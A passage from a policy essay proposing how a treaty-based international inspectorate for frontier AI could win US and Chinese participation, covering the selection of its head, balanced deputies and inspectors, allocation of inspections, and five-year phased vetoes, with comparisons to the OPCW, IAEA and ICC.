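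Their conduct in the OPCW and the IAEA only partly supports this objection. The United States failed to stop ElBaradei's third term and remained in the IAEA. Its commitment to the OPCW was weaker, since in 2002 it threatened to bring the organization down if Bustani stayed, but the members gave way and the threat was never tested. China and Russia stayed in the OPCW after losing the vote on naming perpetrators, and Russia has stayed even without a seat on the Executive Council. The United States and China also accepted the Convention's rule on challenge inspections, even though neither can veto an inspection of its own territory.

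But the United States and China had little to lose in most of these disputes. The findings concerned Iraq, Iran and Syria, and as recognised nuclear-weapon states, the two powers do not have to put all their nuclear material under IAEA safeguards. The ICC is a closer comparison for AI because it could prosecute their citizens. Neither country has joined it, and the United States is now urging members to leave. Venezuela announced its withdrawal hours after Khan's removal, complaining of bias against the global South (NPR's *ICC member states vote to remove chief prosecutor Karim Khan* (2026)). *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, as evidence that a state can leave a treaty with limited consequences.

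The objection is therefore stronger as a reason powerful states might not join than as a reason they might leave. Great powers have tolerated heads they disliked in organisations that mostly inspected others. There is no comparable record of the United States or China accepting independent findings about something as valuable to them as frontier AI. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) answers critics of an "IAEA for AI" by pointing to considerable agreement among the key states that frontier AI could threaten national security. But a government that agrees could still refuse to let foreigners inspect its own AI.

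Giving both powers a veto over everything would not solve the problem either. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* points out that states with a Security Council veto can protect themselves and their allies from the consequences of breaking nuclear rules, and recommends that AI governance prevent this. An inspectorate that could report only what both powers accepted would tell other countries very little. It would also be of limited use to the powers, since each would want it mainly to catch the other breaking the rules.

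A better compromise would give the two powers equal influence over the choice of the head and very little over what happens after a finding. Each could strike three names from a list of ten candidates from other countries, and the conference would choose from the four or more that remained. Hans Blix's record suggests that a head whom every great power has accepted can still contradict them. However, the powers might strike the strongest candidates first. If they insist on a veto, it is least harmful when the head is being chosen, because nobody yet knows what the head will find.

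Each power could also have a deputy and the same number of inspectors, with access to the same evidence at the same time. The deputies could attach objections to a report but not delay it, and neither would be next in line to become head. This would reassure each government that the other was not secretly running the inspectorate. But the deputies and inspectors might pass commercial secrets to their governments, so companies would want strict limits on what the deputies could copy. The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification* required the secretariat to give every member the names, nationalities and qualifications of its proposed inspectors. A similar list would let each power check that the numbers were equal, but either power could also use it to impose sanctions on the people named.

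Equal treatment is harder to define for the inspections themselves. If each country accepted 20 visits a year, China would receive about seven times as many visits per unit of computing power, because the United States has about seven times as much computing power. If the 40 visits were divided in proportion to computing power, about 35 would go to the United States. The treaty could divide routine visits in proportion and allow each country the same number of short-notice inspections of the other.

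Member governments would also find it easier to accept findings that carried no automatic penalties. They could meet within a week of a reported violation and decide what to do. The accused power would have less reason to attack the head, although a proven violation might go unpunished.

If neither power would accept the three-quarters rule at the start, the treaty could let each veto short-notice inspections of its own sites for the first five years. The head would have to publish every veto. After five years the three-quarters rule would apply unless two-thirds of all members voted to extend the vetoes. Like the JIM's mandate, the vetoes would end if the members did nothing, and a power that wanted to keep its own would need 40 votes in a body of 60. It could still threaten to leave when the five years were up, but by then it would also be giving up its inspections of the other power.
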